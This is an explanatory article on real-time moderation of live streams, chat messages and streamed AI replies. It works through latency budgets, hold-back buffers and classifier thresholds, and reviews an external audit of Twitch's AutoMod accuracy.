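# Real-time moderation of live streams and of AI output as it is generated

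## How live streams, chat and AI replies reach their audience

Real-time moderation means checking material for harmful or forbidden content while an audience is receiving it, or just before. Livestream platforms such as Twitch and YouTube moderate video broadcasts this way, along with the chat messages viewers post beside them. Companies that run large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do something similar with their models' replies, because a chatbot usually displays a reply while the model is still writing it.

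When someone uploads an ordinary video, the company that runs the service (the operator) has the complete file and can spend an hour checking it before anyone watches. But viewers of a live broadcast watch the ninth minute before the tenth exists, and a chatbot's user reads the first sentence of an answer before the last has been generated. The operator can judge what exists so far, accepting that the rest may change its judgment, or it can delay delivery until there is more to judge, which makes the material less live. Its ability to do either depends on the route the material takes to its audience, especially the last point where the operator can still block it.

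### Live video

*What is live streaming?*, an introduction by the delivery network company Cloudflare, gives the example of Alice, who streams video from her phone in her kitchen to Bob on the other side of the country. Her phone first encodes the video, converting it into a standard digital format and compressing it. Compression leaves out whatever has not changed since the previous frame, so the phone sends the kitchen wall once and after that mostly the movement of Alice's face.

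On a large platform the video then passes through several of the operator's own machines. Puri, Lafata and colleagues (2022), in *Ingesting Live Video Streams at Global Scale*, describe how this works at Twitch, Amazon's livestream service. Twitch maintains nearly a hundred entry points around the world. Software at the entry point accepts the broadcaster's video, looks up which of Twitch's data centres should process it, and forwards it there over a private network. The data centre transcodes the video, converting it into several versions at different quality levels, so that viewers with weak connections can watch too. Hayashi, Paxinos and Shen (2021), in *Low Latency, High Reach*, illustrate the scale with 300,000 broadcasters at five quality levels each, which would make 1.5 million streams. All five versions of a broadcast show the same events, so the platform needs to check only one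 of them, though it has to stop all five to cut off the broadcast.

The data centre sends the video to a content delivery network, a large set of servers in many places that keep temporary copies close to viewers. The network delivers the video as a series of short files. Apple's *Enabling Low-Latency HTTP Live Streaming (HLS)* describes a common method, of which Twitch has its own version. The server publishes and keeps updating a playlist, which lists the newest files, and the player on the viewer's device reads the list and requests each file in turn. A regular file, or segment, might hold 6 seconds of video. In the low-latency version, the server also publishes those 6 seconds as 30 parts of 200 milliseconds, each as soon as it is ready. The player can request a part before it exists, and the server keeps the request open until the part is ready.

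The player has to request each video file, so the operator can block a file until the server sends it, either by leaving it out of the playlist or by refusing the player's request. Apple's rules already allow a server to drop a part that it has announced, for instance when an advertising break ends early. However, delivery servers near the viewers hold copies of recent segments, so stopping the video at the data centre does not by itself remove those copies.

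Once the server has responded, the file is on the viewer's device. Hayashi and colleagues explain that the player downloads and stores some video ahead of time so that the picture keeps moving when the connection falters. In a 2018 talk, Shen put Twitch's median delay from camera to screen at 4.5 seconds, with the player accounting for a little under 2.5 seconds of that. YouTube's fastest setting keeps most viewers less than 5 seconds behind the broadcaster, according to its *Understand live streaming latency*. A viewer can therefore keep watching stored video for a moment after the operator has cut the broadcast. Twitch writes its own player and could in principle make it discard that video on command, but the command would have to arrive in time and the software on the viewer's device would have to carry it out.

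The operator can also stop a stream where the video comes in. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells Twitch's video technology to other companies as the Interactive Video Service (IVS). Its *StopStream* command disconnects a broadcaster's incoming video. AWS cautions that many broadcasting programs reconnect automatically, so an operator that wants a permanent stop may first need to revoke the stream key, the code that lets a broadcaster's software send video to the channel.

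### Chat messages

A chat message takes a shorter route and is sent whole, after the viewer has typed it and pressed a key. Twitch (2015) described this route in an overview of its engineering. A server at the edge of the network received the message, and a component called Clue checked whether the sender was banned from the channel, was a subscriber or was showing abusive behaviour. A distribution system then copied the message to the other edge servers, which passed it on to everyone in the room.

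That account is more than a decade old and the components have probably changed, but Twitch still checks messages before they appear. According to Twitch's *Sending and Receiving Chat Messages*, Twitch replies immediately to a program that submits a message, stating whether it sent the message on and, if not, why. One possible reason is that AutoMod, Twitch's automatic chat filter, has held the message for review.

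Amazon's chat service for other companies lets a customer attach its own program to a chat room, and runs that program on every message before delivering it, according to AWS's *IVS Chat Message Review Handler*. The program receives the text and the sender's identity and internet address. It then allows or denies the message, and it can also alter the text. If it denies the message, nobody in the room receives it, and the sender gets an error that may include the reason. The customer can choose what happens when the program crashes or takes too long, but the default, according to AWS's *MessageReviewHandler*, is to deliver the message unchecked.

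A service's last chance to stop a chat message comes just before it copies the message to the room. What operators call deletion happens afterwards and is less effective. AWS's *DeleteMessage*, for example, tells the apps of everyone in the room to remove the message from the screen and chat history. Twitch sends similar notices, but according to its *IRC Concepts*, a program that connects through Twitch's older text interface receives them only if it has requested them in advance. Otherwise, the program keeps the message. Anyone who has already read the message will also still remember it. There may be many such readers, because Twitch lets several channels merge their chats and copies each message into all of them.

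### Replies from a language model

A language model writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A common word is often a single token, and a rare one may take several. To begin a reply, the model processes the user's request and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text to get the next. This repeats until the model produces an end-of-reply marker or reaches a length limit. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, compare most language models to a typewriter because they produce one token at a time, from left to right.

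The prefix is the part of a reply that the model has written so far. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* points out that a model of this kind cannot revise past tokens, so the tokens that a check has already examined will not change. Later tokens can still change what the prefix means. For example, a prefix that names two cleaning products and describes the gas they give off together could be the start of a safety warning or of instructions for making the gas.

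DiffusionGemma, an experimental model from Google, generates text in blocks rather than one token at a time. It starts each block with 256 random tokens and revises them all together over several passes before moving on to the next. Any word may change until the block is final, so it makes sense for a check to wait for the whole block, about 190 words. Google still recommends its standard models where quality matters most. The gain in speed is largest for a single user on a single machine, so large chatbot services, which handle thousands of requests at once, have less reason to switch.

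An AI model writes its reply token by token, but the reply can be sent whole or in parts. By default, OpenAI's programming interface (API), through which other companies build its models into their own products, sends a reply only once it is complete. A developer who does not want users to wait can turn on streaming, and the server then sends the beginning of the reply while the model writes the rest. *Streaming API responses*, OpenAI's guide for those developers, warns that streaming makes moderation harder because partial replies "may be more difficult to evaluate". Developers can ask OpenAI to return moderation scores with a reply, but the scores arrive only when the full reply is available. If a developer streams the text and relies on these scores alone, users will have read the reply by the time the scores arrive.

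The server's last chance to stop a piece of a streamed reply comes just before sending it, so a single reply has many stopping points. If the reply passes through another company's product, that company can also stop it by collecting the pieces on its own server before showing them to anyone. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes what the receiving company's application gets when a classifier ends a reply. The application receives some text and then, instead of the normal ending, a notice that gives the policy category involved, such as cyber harm. The response still counts as successful, so a developer who monitors only error rates will not see the stop. The application already has the partial text by then, and its developer has to decide whether to keep showing it to the user.

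All of this assumes that the model runs on an operator's servers. Anyone can download DiffusionGemma and run it on their own computer, where no operator can stop its output.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

Human moderators cannot review everything in the seconds available, so a classifier usually screens material first, sorting it into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. Engineers typically build this kind of program by training a model on examples that people have labelled. The classifier gives each new item a score, often between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the item is to be harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system acts on anything that scores above it.

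*Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of Google's machine learning course, uses the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both emails go to the spam folder. With a threshold of 0.95, only the first does. If the second email is genuine, the lower threshold has caused a false positive, which means the filter stopped something harmless. If it is spam, the higher threshold has caused a missed case, or false negative.

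Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more missed cases, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both, the operator needs a better classifier or more material for it to judge, and waiting for more material adds delay. Google advises against a threshold of 0.5 when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other or when the target is rare. With a rare target, even a low error rate can produce far more false positives than correct detections. If one email in 10,000 is spam, a filter that wrongly flags 1 in 100 genuine emails will put about a hundred genuine emails in the spam folder for every piece of spam.

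Some mistakes are unrelated to the threshold. YouTube scans all live streams for copyrighted material, and it acknowledges in *Copyright issues with live streams* that it may interrupt a broadcaster who has paid for a licence if the owner of the material has not put the channel on a list of permitted users. The software has recognised the material correctly, but it cannot tell from the video that the broadcaster has a licence.

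### What the operator controls

A chat message is complete when the viewer sends it, so the check can cover the entire text. However, a message that looks innocent on its own can turn out to be part of a harassment campaign.

Live video shows events that the platform does not control. Cutting a broadcast keeps viewers from seeing what happens next but does not stop it from happening. The platform also cannot slow the event down to allow more time for checking. If it pauses delivery for ten seconds, the camera keeps filming, and the platform has ten more seconds of video to check when the pause ends.

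A model's reply, by contrast, is generated on the operator's own machine, so the operator can pause the model after any token, run a check for as long as the user will wait, and then let the model continue. No backlog builds up during the pause. If the operator stops the model for good, it never generates the rest of the reply.

Within these limits, an operator has a few options. It can hold material back from the audience until a program or a person has checked it, then release it if it passes. Twitch's AutoMod holds risky chat messages until the channel's moderators approve or deny them. An operator can do the same with video and model text by keeping a short stretch that already exists on the server, in a hold-back buffer, while the check runs.

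If the audience is already receiving the material, the operator can end the broadcast or the reply partway through. It can also withdraw what it has delivered, for example by deleting a chat message, but this relies on the receiving app and comes too late for anyone who has already seen or heard it. A third option is to replace the material. Amazon's chat service lets a customer's program deliver an edited message in place of the original. When one of its models refuses a request, Anthropic recommends passing the request to another of its models, so that the user does not simply get a refusal.

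Operators often use these measures in sequence. When YouTube finds someone else's material in a live stream, it may first replace the video with a placeholder image and warn the broadcaster. The stream can continue if the broadcaster removes the material; otherwise, YouTube interrupts or ends it.

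## Working out how much time a check has

The latency budget of a check is how long it can take without delaying the audience too much or coming too late. It depends on how quickly harmful material becomes recognisable, how often the system checks for it, how fast the system reacts, and how long the operator holds material before sending it on. The same sum relates these quantities for video and text.

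### The exposure sum

The exposure window is the harmful material that the audience receives before a stop takes effect. Its length, in seconds of video or tokens of text, is:

> exposure = max(0, evidence time + wait until the next check + classifier time + stop time − hold-back)

The clock starts when the first harmful frame or word reaches the point where the classifier can examine it.

Evidence time is the amount of harmful material the classifier needs before its score passes the threshold. A forbidden symbol may be recognisable in a single frame, while a fight can look like a dance for several seconds. Lowering the threshold shortens the evidence time but produces more false positives.

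The wait arises because most systems check at intervals. If a system examines one frame every 2 seconds, an act that becomes recognisable just after one check goes unnoticed for almost 2 seconds. The average wait is half the interval, but an operator that wants a guarantee has to allow for the full interval.

Classifier time runs from sending the material to the classifier until the score comes back, so it includes time in a queue and on the network. Published measurements can leave out both. Artificial Analysis ran nearly all the classifiers in its *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* on its own machines, timed each one on the machine that ran it, and sent one request at a time. A busy service sends many requests at once from other machines, so it should expect longer times.

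Stop time is the time from the score until the operator stops sending the content. For video, this includes passing the command to the servers that deliver the stream, while for text the server only has to stop sending tokens.

Hold-back is the time between the classifier getting access to the material and the operator sending it on. If it is at least as long as the other four terms together, the operator can stop harmful material before anyone receives it, and the exposure is zero. A chat server that waits for the classifier's verdict before copying a message to the room achieves this automatically, but the sender and readers have to wait while the classifier runs.

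A check can use only the delay between the classifier and the last point where the operator can stop the video. Video stored in the player, which accounted for about half of Twitch's delay in 2018, can still play after the operator cuts the stream, so this delay postpones a harmful scene without reducing how much of it the viewer sees. Delay between the camera and the classifier does not help either, because it holds up the check as much as the audience.

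If the operator can make the player discard its stored video, the length of that video also counts as hold-back, but only on devices that carry out the command in time.

Once an operator has decided how much exposure it will tolerate, it can rearrange the sum to find the classifier's latency budget:

> longest classifier time = hold-back + tolerated exposure − evidence time − wait − stop time

If the result is negative, even an instant classifier would be too late, and the operator has to change one of the other terms.

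### How far viewers are behind the camera

Live video always reaches viewers with some delay, which YouTube attributes mainly to the player's store of upcoming video. *Low Latency Live Streaming* (2026), by the video-calling software company OpenVidu, explains that a player using ordinary segments typically collects two or three of them before it starts. With 6-second segments, this puts the viewer at least 12 to 18 seconds behind.

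HLS, which sends video as a series of short files called segments, has a similar rule that lets a server recommend how far behind the newest video a player should start. *HTTP Live Streaming 2nd Edition* (Pantos, 2026) sets the minimum for ordinary playback at three times the longest segment length that the playlist declares. The declared length can matter more than the real one. *Reducing latency when TARGETDURATION is conservative*, a message to a mailing list for HLS developers, describes a service with 2-second segments that had declared a maximum of 6 seconds to be safe. Viewers using Apple's player were more than 18 seconds behind.

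The specification calls this distance "HOLD-BACK", but it differs from the hold-back in the exposure sum because the server has already published those segments and the player has normally downloaded some or all of them.

In low-latency mode, the player starts closer to the newest video because it measures its distance in parts instead of whole segments. According to Pantos, it should start at least three parts behind, which is 0.6 seconds with 200-millisecond parts. In a sample playlist from Apple with 4-second segments and parts of a third of a second, a low-latency player would start 1 second behind the newest video, and an older player would start 12 seconds behind.

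Operators generally use WebRTC, a technology designed for video calls, to get the total delay below a second. It sends a continuous flow of small packets, which ordinary web servers cannot store and copy as they do files, so large audiences are harder to serve. AWS's *Amazon Interactive Video Service Features* lists a limit of 25,000 viewers for its WebRTC service, against millions for its file-based one. AWS advertises delays that can be below 300 milliseconds. Fora Soft, a software developer, found only one independent test of WebRTC sent through a delivery network. That test measured a longer delay, and Fora Soft advises customers to plan for 0.6 to 1.3 seconds.

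These are the delays from camera to screen, including a figure for sports broadcasts from CDN Alliance's *Low Latency Streaming* (2025), a white paper by a trade body for delivery networks:

| Delivery method | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary segments, live sports | typically 30–45 s | CDN Alliance |
| Ordinary HLS segments, general | 5–30 s | OpenVidu |
| YouTube, low-latency setting | under 10 s for most viewers | YouTube |
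| YouTube, ultra-low-latency setting | under 5 s for most viewers | YouTube |
| Amazon IVS, low-latency | 3–5 s | AWS |
| WebRTC through a delivery network, as tested | 0.58–1.30 s | Fora Soft |
| Amazon IVS, real-time | can be under 0.3 s | AWS |

Ordinary segments give the operator a little time to check video without adding delay. The server has to finish a segment before a player can request it, so the first frame of a 6-second segment waits about 6 seconds on the operator's side and the last frame hardly waits. A classifier that examines frames as they arrive gains 3 seconds on average, or 0.1 seconds with 200-millisecond parts.

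Broadcasters who use an encoder can choose a setting with a longer delay on YouTube, but those who stream from a webcam or phone cannot, because YouTube always sets up their streams for interaction with the audience. As a result, the streams that are easiest to start, which need only a phone, are among those that leave the least time for a check.

### The broadcast delay

Television stations solved the same problem by adding hold-back on purpose. Atlas Obscura's *How ‘Live’ is Live TV?* describes how engineers did this with magnetic tape. They placed the tape paths of two machines about nine feet apart, and the tape, running at 15 inches per second, took seven seconds to travel between them. Stations now keep the delayed programme on a file server or in a box with a large memory. To remove something, staff press a button on a device called a dump box.

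According to ArtsJournal's *How They Censor Live TV*, the person responsible watches both the live action and the version going out to viewers, which is typically 5 to 10 seconds behind. Some equipment allows a longer delay, such as a machine described in AVNetwork's *Crystal Vision Releases Profanity Delay System for Audio and Video* that can hold high-definition video for up to 20 seconds.

The station adds this delay before it transmits anything, so all of it counts as hold-back. Seven seconds can be enough because the other terms are small. One person watches one programme continuously, so there is no wait between checks, and a swear word takes about a second to hear. That leaves the person several seconds to decide and press the button.

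In the *FCC Joint Comments*, a filing about the US Federal Communications Commission's indecency rules, broadcasters said that even trained and experienced staff could not catch everything. They were objecting to large fines, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty. They also said that, to avoid the fines, they cut material that might have been acceptable.

People watching an awards ceremony at home do not notice a seven-second delay, because nothing they do affects the stage. On an interactive stream, viewers type questions and the broadcaster answers them aloud. A viewer waits the full video delay to hear the answer, and by the time the broadcaster reads a comment, the moment it refers to has passed. According to OpenVidu, the exchange stops working when the broadcaster is reading messages ten seconds out of date.

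Sellers also have a financial reason to object to delay. AWS describes Voggt, a service where sellers hold live auctions of about a minute each. Its users began to complain when the median delay was 8 seconds. AWS is promoting the faster product that Voggt adopted, but the complaint is plausible because a bidder who is 8 seconds behind misses more than a tenth of each auction.

### An example with live video

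The figures in this example are invented. A platform's classifier needs 3 seconds of footage of a violent act to recognise it. The platform examines one frame every 2 seconds, the classifier takes 0.5 seconds, and cutting the stream takes another 0.5 seconds. The platform delays all video by 5 seconds.

> 3 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 5 = 1 second of exposure

This is the worst case, in which the act becomes recognisable just after a check. If acts begin at random moments, the wait for the next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 seconds. The hold-back covers any wait of 1 second or less, so half of the acts never reach the audience. The average exposure across all acts is a quarter of a second.

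A faster classifier would help little here, since halving the classifier's time saves only a quarter of a second. To prevent any exposure even in the worst case, the classifier would have to finish in 5 − 3 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5 seconds, which is impossible.

Evidence time and the wait are the largest terms, and the platform can remove the exposure by shortening either by a second. To shorten the wait, it could examine a frame every second instead of every 2 seconds, which would double the number of frames. With 300,000 broadcasters live at once, the number Hayashi and colleagues used to illustrate a platform's scale, the load would rise from 150,000 to 300,000 frames a second. Deciding after 2 seconds of evidence instead of 3 needs no extra computing power, but the classifier would make more mistakes.

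The platform could also hold video back for 6 seconds instead of 5. This would take little extra computing, but it would add a second of delay for every viewer of every harmless stream. Even with a 5-second hold, a stream that is otherwise 4 seconds behind would run 9 seconds behind, which is longer than the delay Voggt's users complained about.

Now suppose that the classifier cannot cut a stream by itself and has to send it to a human reviewer, who takes 60 seconds to decide. The exposure rises from 1 second to 61. Faster sampling or a better classifier now makes almost no difference, because the reviewer's time is nearly all of the total. To hide the whole process from viewers, the platform would need a hold-back of 66 seconds, longer than any delay in the table above.

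A platform can avoid most of this exposure by cutting the stream automatically and asking the reviewer afterwards whether to restore it. This brings the exposure back to 1 second, but a broadcaster whom the classifier flags by mistake is off the air for at least a minute.

### An example with a model's reply

With text, it is easier to count in tokens. In this example, which also uses invented figures, a model writes 80 tokens a second. A streaming classifier scores the reply repeatedly as the model writes it, and needs 30 tokens of harmful text, about 22 words, to recognise the harm. The classifier runs every 16 tokens, and each run takes 0.1 seconds, during which the model writes another 8 tokens. Stopping the reply takes 0.05 seconds, or 4 more tokens.

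> 30 + 16 + 8 + 4 = 58 tokens of exposure

Without hold-back, the user receives up to 58 tokens of harmful text, about 43 words. If the operator always keeps the newest 58 tokens on its server, the user receives none. At 80 tokens per second, the model takes about 0.7 seconds to write 58 tokens, so the first words appear that much later.

The user sees this delay only once. After the first 0.7 seconds, the server releases one earlier token for every new one the model writes, so the text flows at the usual 80 tokens a second. When the model finishes, the server runs a last check and releases the remaining tokens together, about a tenth of a second after the model wrote the last one.

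Pausing the model during every check would cut its speed by a third, because it would stop for 0.1 seconds after every 16 tokens, which take 0.2 seconds to write. A reply of 500 tokens would involve 31 pauses, adding about 3 seconds. The operator would still have to hold back up to 46 tokens to cover the evidence and the wait.

As in the video example, evidence is the largest term, and shortening it makes decisions less reliable. The wait for the next check is the second largest. Running the classifier every 8 tokens instead of every 16 would save as many tokens as making it instant, but would double the number of checks.

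At higher writing speeds, the balance changes. In February 2026 OpenAI gave a speed of 1,000 tokens a second for a new model, according to Willison (2026). If the classifier and the stop take as long as before, such a model writes far more text in the meantime:

| Term | Tokens at 80 a second | Tokens at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 30 | 30 |
| Wait until the next check | 16 | 16 |
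| Classifier time (0.1 s) | 8 | 100 |
| Stop time (0.05 s) | 4 | 50 |
| Total exposure without hold-back | 58 | 196 |
| Delay if the operator holds back the total | 0.7 s | 0.2 s |

Classifier time is now the largest term, so a faster classifier is worth paying for. An operator that shows text immediately exposes the user to more than three times as much text. Holding text back requires a shorter delay, even to cover the larger amount, because the model fills the buffer so quickly.

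### Writing speed and reading speed

Most large models currently write at about the 80 tokens a second in the example, or somewhat more slowly. Artificial Analysis measured 71 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, though another Artificial Analysis page gives 54. OpenAI released that model in September 2026. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports 78.1 tokens a second for the Chinese company DeepSeek's largest model.

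Since 3 November 2026, Artificial Analysis has calculated speed by dividing the number of tokens by the length of the whole request, including the wait before the first token, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. Once text starts to appear on screen, it therefore arrives somewhat faster than the published speed suggests. Speeds from before that date are not directly comparable.

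An adult reads English silently at roughly 240 words a minute, which is 4 words or a little over 5 tokens a second. A model that writes 80 tokens a second is about 15 times as fast. It finishes a 500-token reply in just over 6 seconds, while the user needs about a minute and a half to read it. A user who reads from the top will therefore not catch up with the released text, even if the server holds back the newest 58 tokens.

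Users will notice the 0.7-second hold-back at the start less if they already have a long wait. Many current models reason at length before they begin to answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives a wait of 214 seconds before the first token of the answer at the highest effort setting, and a median of 16 seconds for models in a similar price range. An extra 0.7 seconds hardly matters next to those waits. At its low effort setting, GPT-6 Astra starts to answer after 2.46 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis, and the hold-back would lengthen that wait by more than a quarter.

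An operator could shorten even this delay by showing text more slowly than the model writes it. If the screen shows 10 tokens a second, about twice reading speed, the model gets 70 tokens further ahead of the display every second and builds the 58-token buffer in less than a second. The first few words would get less protection than the rest. The slow display would also annoy anyone who wants to skip to the last paragraph or copy a block of code, because the 500-token reply would take 50 seconds to appear.

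Slow reading also limits the harm an unprotected reply does to a person who is only reading along. The 58 exposed tokens appear within 0.7 seconds but take about 11 seconds to read, so if the app removes them as soon as the classifier stops the reply, the user may have read only a few words. This doesn't help if the app leaves the text on screen, or if the recipient is another program, which can save or act on each token as it arrives.

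## Checking live chat messages before they appear

Checking chat messages before delivery keeps viewers from seeing a harmful message only if the check recognises it as harmful. A person still has to review doubtful messages while the conversation is going on.

### How Twitch holds a message

When Twitch launched AutoMod in December 2016, its channels relied on moderators to remove harmful messages, and Twitch (2016) acknowledged that people sometimes read those messages before moderators removed them. AutoMod scores each message against the channel's settings before other viewers can see it, and Twitch delivers the message if it passes. Otherwise, Twitch holds it in a queue that only the streamer and the channel's moderators can see, with the category and the suspicious words marked. A moderator can then allow the message, which posts it under the sender's name, or deny it, which keeps it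 hidden from other viewers.

Streamers on Twitch can set AutoMod to an overall level from 0, which turns it off, to 4. Twitch's instructions for developers list eight filters. Four cover hatred or prejudice: one each for disability, for race, ethnicity or religion, for sexuality and gender, and for misogyny. The others cover aggression, bullying, swearing and sexual terms. Streamers can also set each filter separately, because an overall level doesn't apply the same setting to all of them. Moving from overall level 3 to 4, for example, raises the swearing filter from 0, which is no filtering, to 4, the strictest setting. In July 2024, Tubefilter (2024) reported that Twitch was adding a category for sexual harassment.

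Streamers can also block words and phrases of their own. Twitch blocks any message that contains all the words in a blocked phrase, in any order, so a streamer who blocks "go home" because people shout it at foreigners will also block "my brother is home, I have to go". An asterisk at the start or end of a term covers its variations. A second list lets chosen terms past AutoMod's defaults. Petrocelli (2017) announced both lists for Twitch when AutoMod was screening about 20% of all chat on the site.

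AutoMod holds only the messages it flags, but a channel can also delay every message by 2, 4 or 6 seconds for everyone except its moderators, much like a broadcast delay. According to Twitch4J's *Class ChatSettings*, this gives moderators and bots a chance to remove messages before viewers see them. *Moderation delay*, a help page for a chat add-on to the video software PeerTube, advises streamers not to go above 4 or 5 seconds. It suggests that one second is enough if a bot is deleting swear words, because the bot doesn't need time to read.

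In November 2021, Twitch added a detector for banned viewers who return under new names, which a text-only filter cannot catch. It compares the behaviour and account details of people joining a chat with those of banned accounts, according to the BBC's *Twitch unleashes AI tool to spot banned users*, and is on by default. If the detector rates someone a "likely" ban evader, only the streamer and moderators see that person's messages. They can keep this restriction, monitor the person or impose a ban, as Silicon Republic reported. The detector also alerts the streamer and moderators to "possible" evaders.

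Twitch's instructions describe these controls as a way to monitor people without letting them know. A viewer whom the detector has mistaken for someone else may therefore keep sending messages that get no reply, with no reason to think there is anything to appeal.

### How YouTube does it

YouTube gives streamers fewer settings. According to YouTube's *Moderate live chat*, a channel can hold no messages, potentially inappropriate ones (Basic) or a broader range of them (Strict). Streamers can't choose categories. The channel's list of blocked words also covers close matches, so a simple misspelling may not get past it.

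The streamer or a moderator can show or hide each held message, and it stays hidden until one of them shows it. YouTube then places the message at the time the sender wrote it. In a busy chat, that point has already scrolled off the screen, so most of the live audience will probably miss the message.

On YouTube, moderators can open a record of any participant, which shows when the account joined YouTube, up to 50 of its public messages per stream, and how many times in the past year moderators deleted its messages, put it in a timeout or hid it. Streamers can also make each person wait between messages, or limit chat to subscribers, paying members or a list of approved people. YouTube's page lists no general chat delay and no detector for returning banned users.

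Viewers can also choose whether to filter the chat they see. YouTube's *Learn about Live Chat* describes a "Top chat" view, which may leave out messages that YouTube detects as spam or potentially inappropriate, and a "Live chat" view without that filter. Twitch has a similar filter that each viewer can turn on.

### The 2025 audit of AutoMod

Twitch explains on its site what AutoMod does, but not how often it is right. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) measured its accuracy from outside the company. They opened streaming accounts that nobody else watched, so that ordinary viewers would not see the hateful messages they posted. One program sent messages to the chat, a second recorded those that appeared, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held, with the reason listed for each.

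Twitch allowed each program fewer than 20 messages every 30 seconds and kept banning the programs, so the researchers created 30 developer accounts. They used more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets and sent around 300,000 messages in total between December 2024 and January 2025.

For the main test, they turned on all the filters for discrimination and slurs and set them to level 4:

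| Dataset | Material | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Text that trained annotators wrote to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Statements generated by the language model GPT-3, with the hate mostly implied | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets, with the hate implied | 6% | 3% |
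| All four | | 22% | 16% |

Overall, AutoMod let through 78% of the hateful messages. The result for social media posts is the most worrying, because AutoMod let through four out of five even though the researchers counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive. On DynaHate, it did no better than chance, blocking hateful and harmless messages equally often.

On the Implicit Hate Corpus, AutoMod blocked 5.3% of the hateful tweets at level 1 and only 6.4% at level 4, a stricter setting.

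Shukla and colleagues suspected that AutoMod was reacting mainly to particular words. About 90% of the hateful messages it had missed contained no swear words, while 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages it had blocked did. To test the idea, they took 110 offensive posts without slurs that AutoMod had let through and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. They also altered the spelling or punctuation of terms that AutoMod normally caught every time. The share it caught fell to 4% for some kinds of alteration, although it still recognised most disguised versions of the best-known slurs.

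They also tested how often AutoMod blocks acceptable messages. Twitch's rules allow words that might otherwise be prohibited when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way or as a term of endearment. The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write inoffensive sentences around them, some educational and some supportive. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at level 2 and 98.5% at level 4. The 16% in the table is a better guide to harmless text in general, because it isn't limited to sentences built around sensitive phrases, though it includes the DynaHate material, which people wrote to be confusing. Still, people discussing their own disability or religion are likely to use these phrases. A streamer can add the phrases to the permitted list, but AutoMod will then also allow them when they are used as insults.

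Some messages reached neither the chat nor the moderators' queue. Most contained slurs, and Shukla and colleagues think Twitch removes them with a site-wide word list before AutoMod runs. They count these messages as blocked, so AutoMod accounts for only part of the 22%.

The test streams had no moderators. On a real channel, a moderator could release harmless messages that AutoMod had held and delete hateful ones it had missed. Unless the channel used a chat delay, viewers would see the hateful messages before they were deleted. The audit covered only hate speech in English, and its material came from social media, hired writers and a language model, so it contained little Twitch slang.

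The audit also left out Smart Detection, an AutoMod feature then in beta that learns from what a channel's moderators remove. Shukla and colleagues told Twitch about their findings before publication, and their paper mentions no reply. In May 2026, Twitch announced in *Community First* (2026) that it was adding smart detection to AutoMod, describing it as a model that understands context and updates whenever a moderator acts. If it works as described, it addresses the audit's main criticism, but Twitch gave no error rates with the announcement. The audit's figures describe AutoMod as it was in early 2025.

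### Why word lists are tempting

Looking up a message's words in a list takes a computer far less than a thousandth of a second. The lookup needs only the message, and it can highlight the offending word so that a moderator sees the problem immediately. *ToxiTwitch* (Ansari, Martin and Mashhadi, 2026) puts the volume of Twitch chat at more than 29 billion messages a year, which averages about 920 a second. At that volume, a check that takes so little computation is attractive.

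But better filters are now fast enough for live chat. An experimental classifier that Ansari and colleagues built on a language model took 60 milliseconds per message, a delay that no one in a chat would notice. Checking 920 messages a second would keep about 55 copies of the classifier running on average, and several times as many at peak hours, which is affordable for a company of Amazon's size. A filter can also use the preceding conversation without waiting for it, because those messages are already on the server. AutoMod did not use them when Shukla and colleagues tested it. It blocked 35 of the 100 hateful messages they sent in a row, and the same 35 when they mixed all 100 with 100 harmless ones.

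### What a message means in its room

For *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 4,583 messages from the chats of popular Twitch streamers that had led moderators to act, usually with a timeout or ban. They left out messages that were acted on within a second, since a bot had probably dealt with them. In these chats, 70% of messages had fewer than four words, and about 316 arrived each minute. People wrote in capitals or drew pictures out of punctuation marks to get noticed before their message scrolled away.

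Three regular viewers of live streams then tried to work out which rule each message had broken. They first saw the message alone, then up to two minutes of the preceding chat, and finally the video from the same period. They could not identify the violation in 33% of cases from the message alone. Adding the chat reduced this to 8.5%, and adding the video reduced it to 7.5%. The small gain from video matters because video takes much more computation to analyse than chat.

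Part of the reason is that many of the rules concern the conversation itself. The viewers found 32 cases of someone bringing up another streamer, which many channels forbid, when they saw only the message, and 476 when they also saw the chat. In 6.6% of cases, the viewers needed knowledge from outside the stream, either of Twitch slang or of the streamer's life or earlier broadcasts.

Moon and colleagues also tested four existing classifiers on an equal mix of harmless messages and messages that the viewers had recognised as harassment or discrimination without seeing any context. The best classifier, a content filter from OpenAI, caught 55% of the toxic messages, and the worst, also from OpenAI, caught 11%. Between 86% and 95% of the messages they flagged were toxic, depending on the classifier.

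The paper's results table gives these two sets of figures the other way round, but its columns are almost certainly swapped. Half of the messages were toxic, so a classifier that caught 94% of the toxic ones would be right at least 48% of the time, even if it also flagged every harmless message. The printed table gives an accuracy of only 11%. With the columns switched back, the result resembles Shukla and colleagues' finding that AutoMod misses most of what it should catch.

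Moon and colleagues then trained their own models and found that the right context improved performance by 35%. The messages closest in time to the one under review were the most useful.

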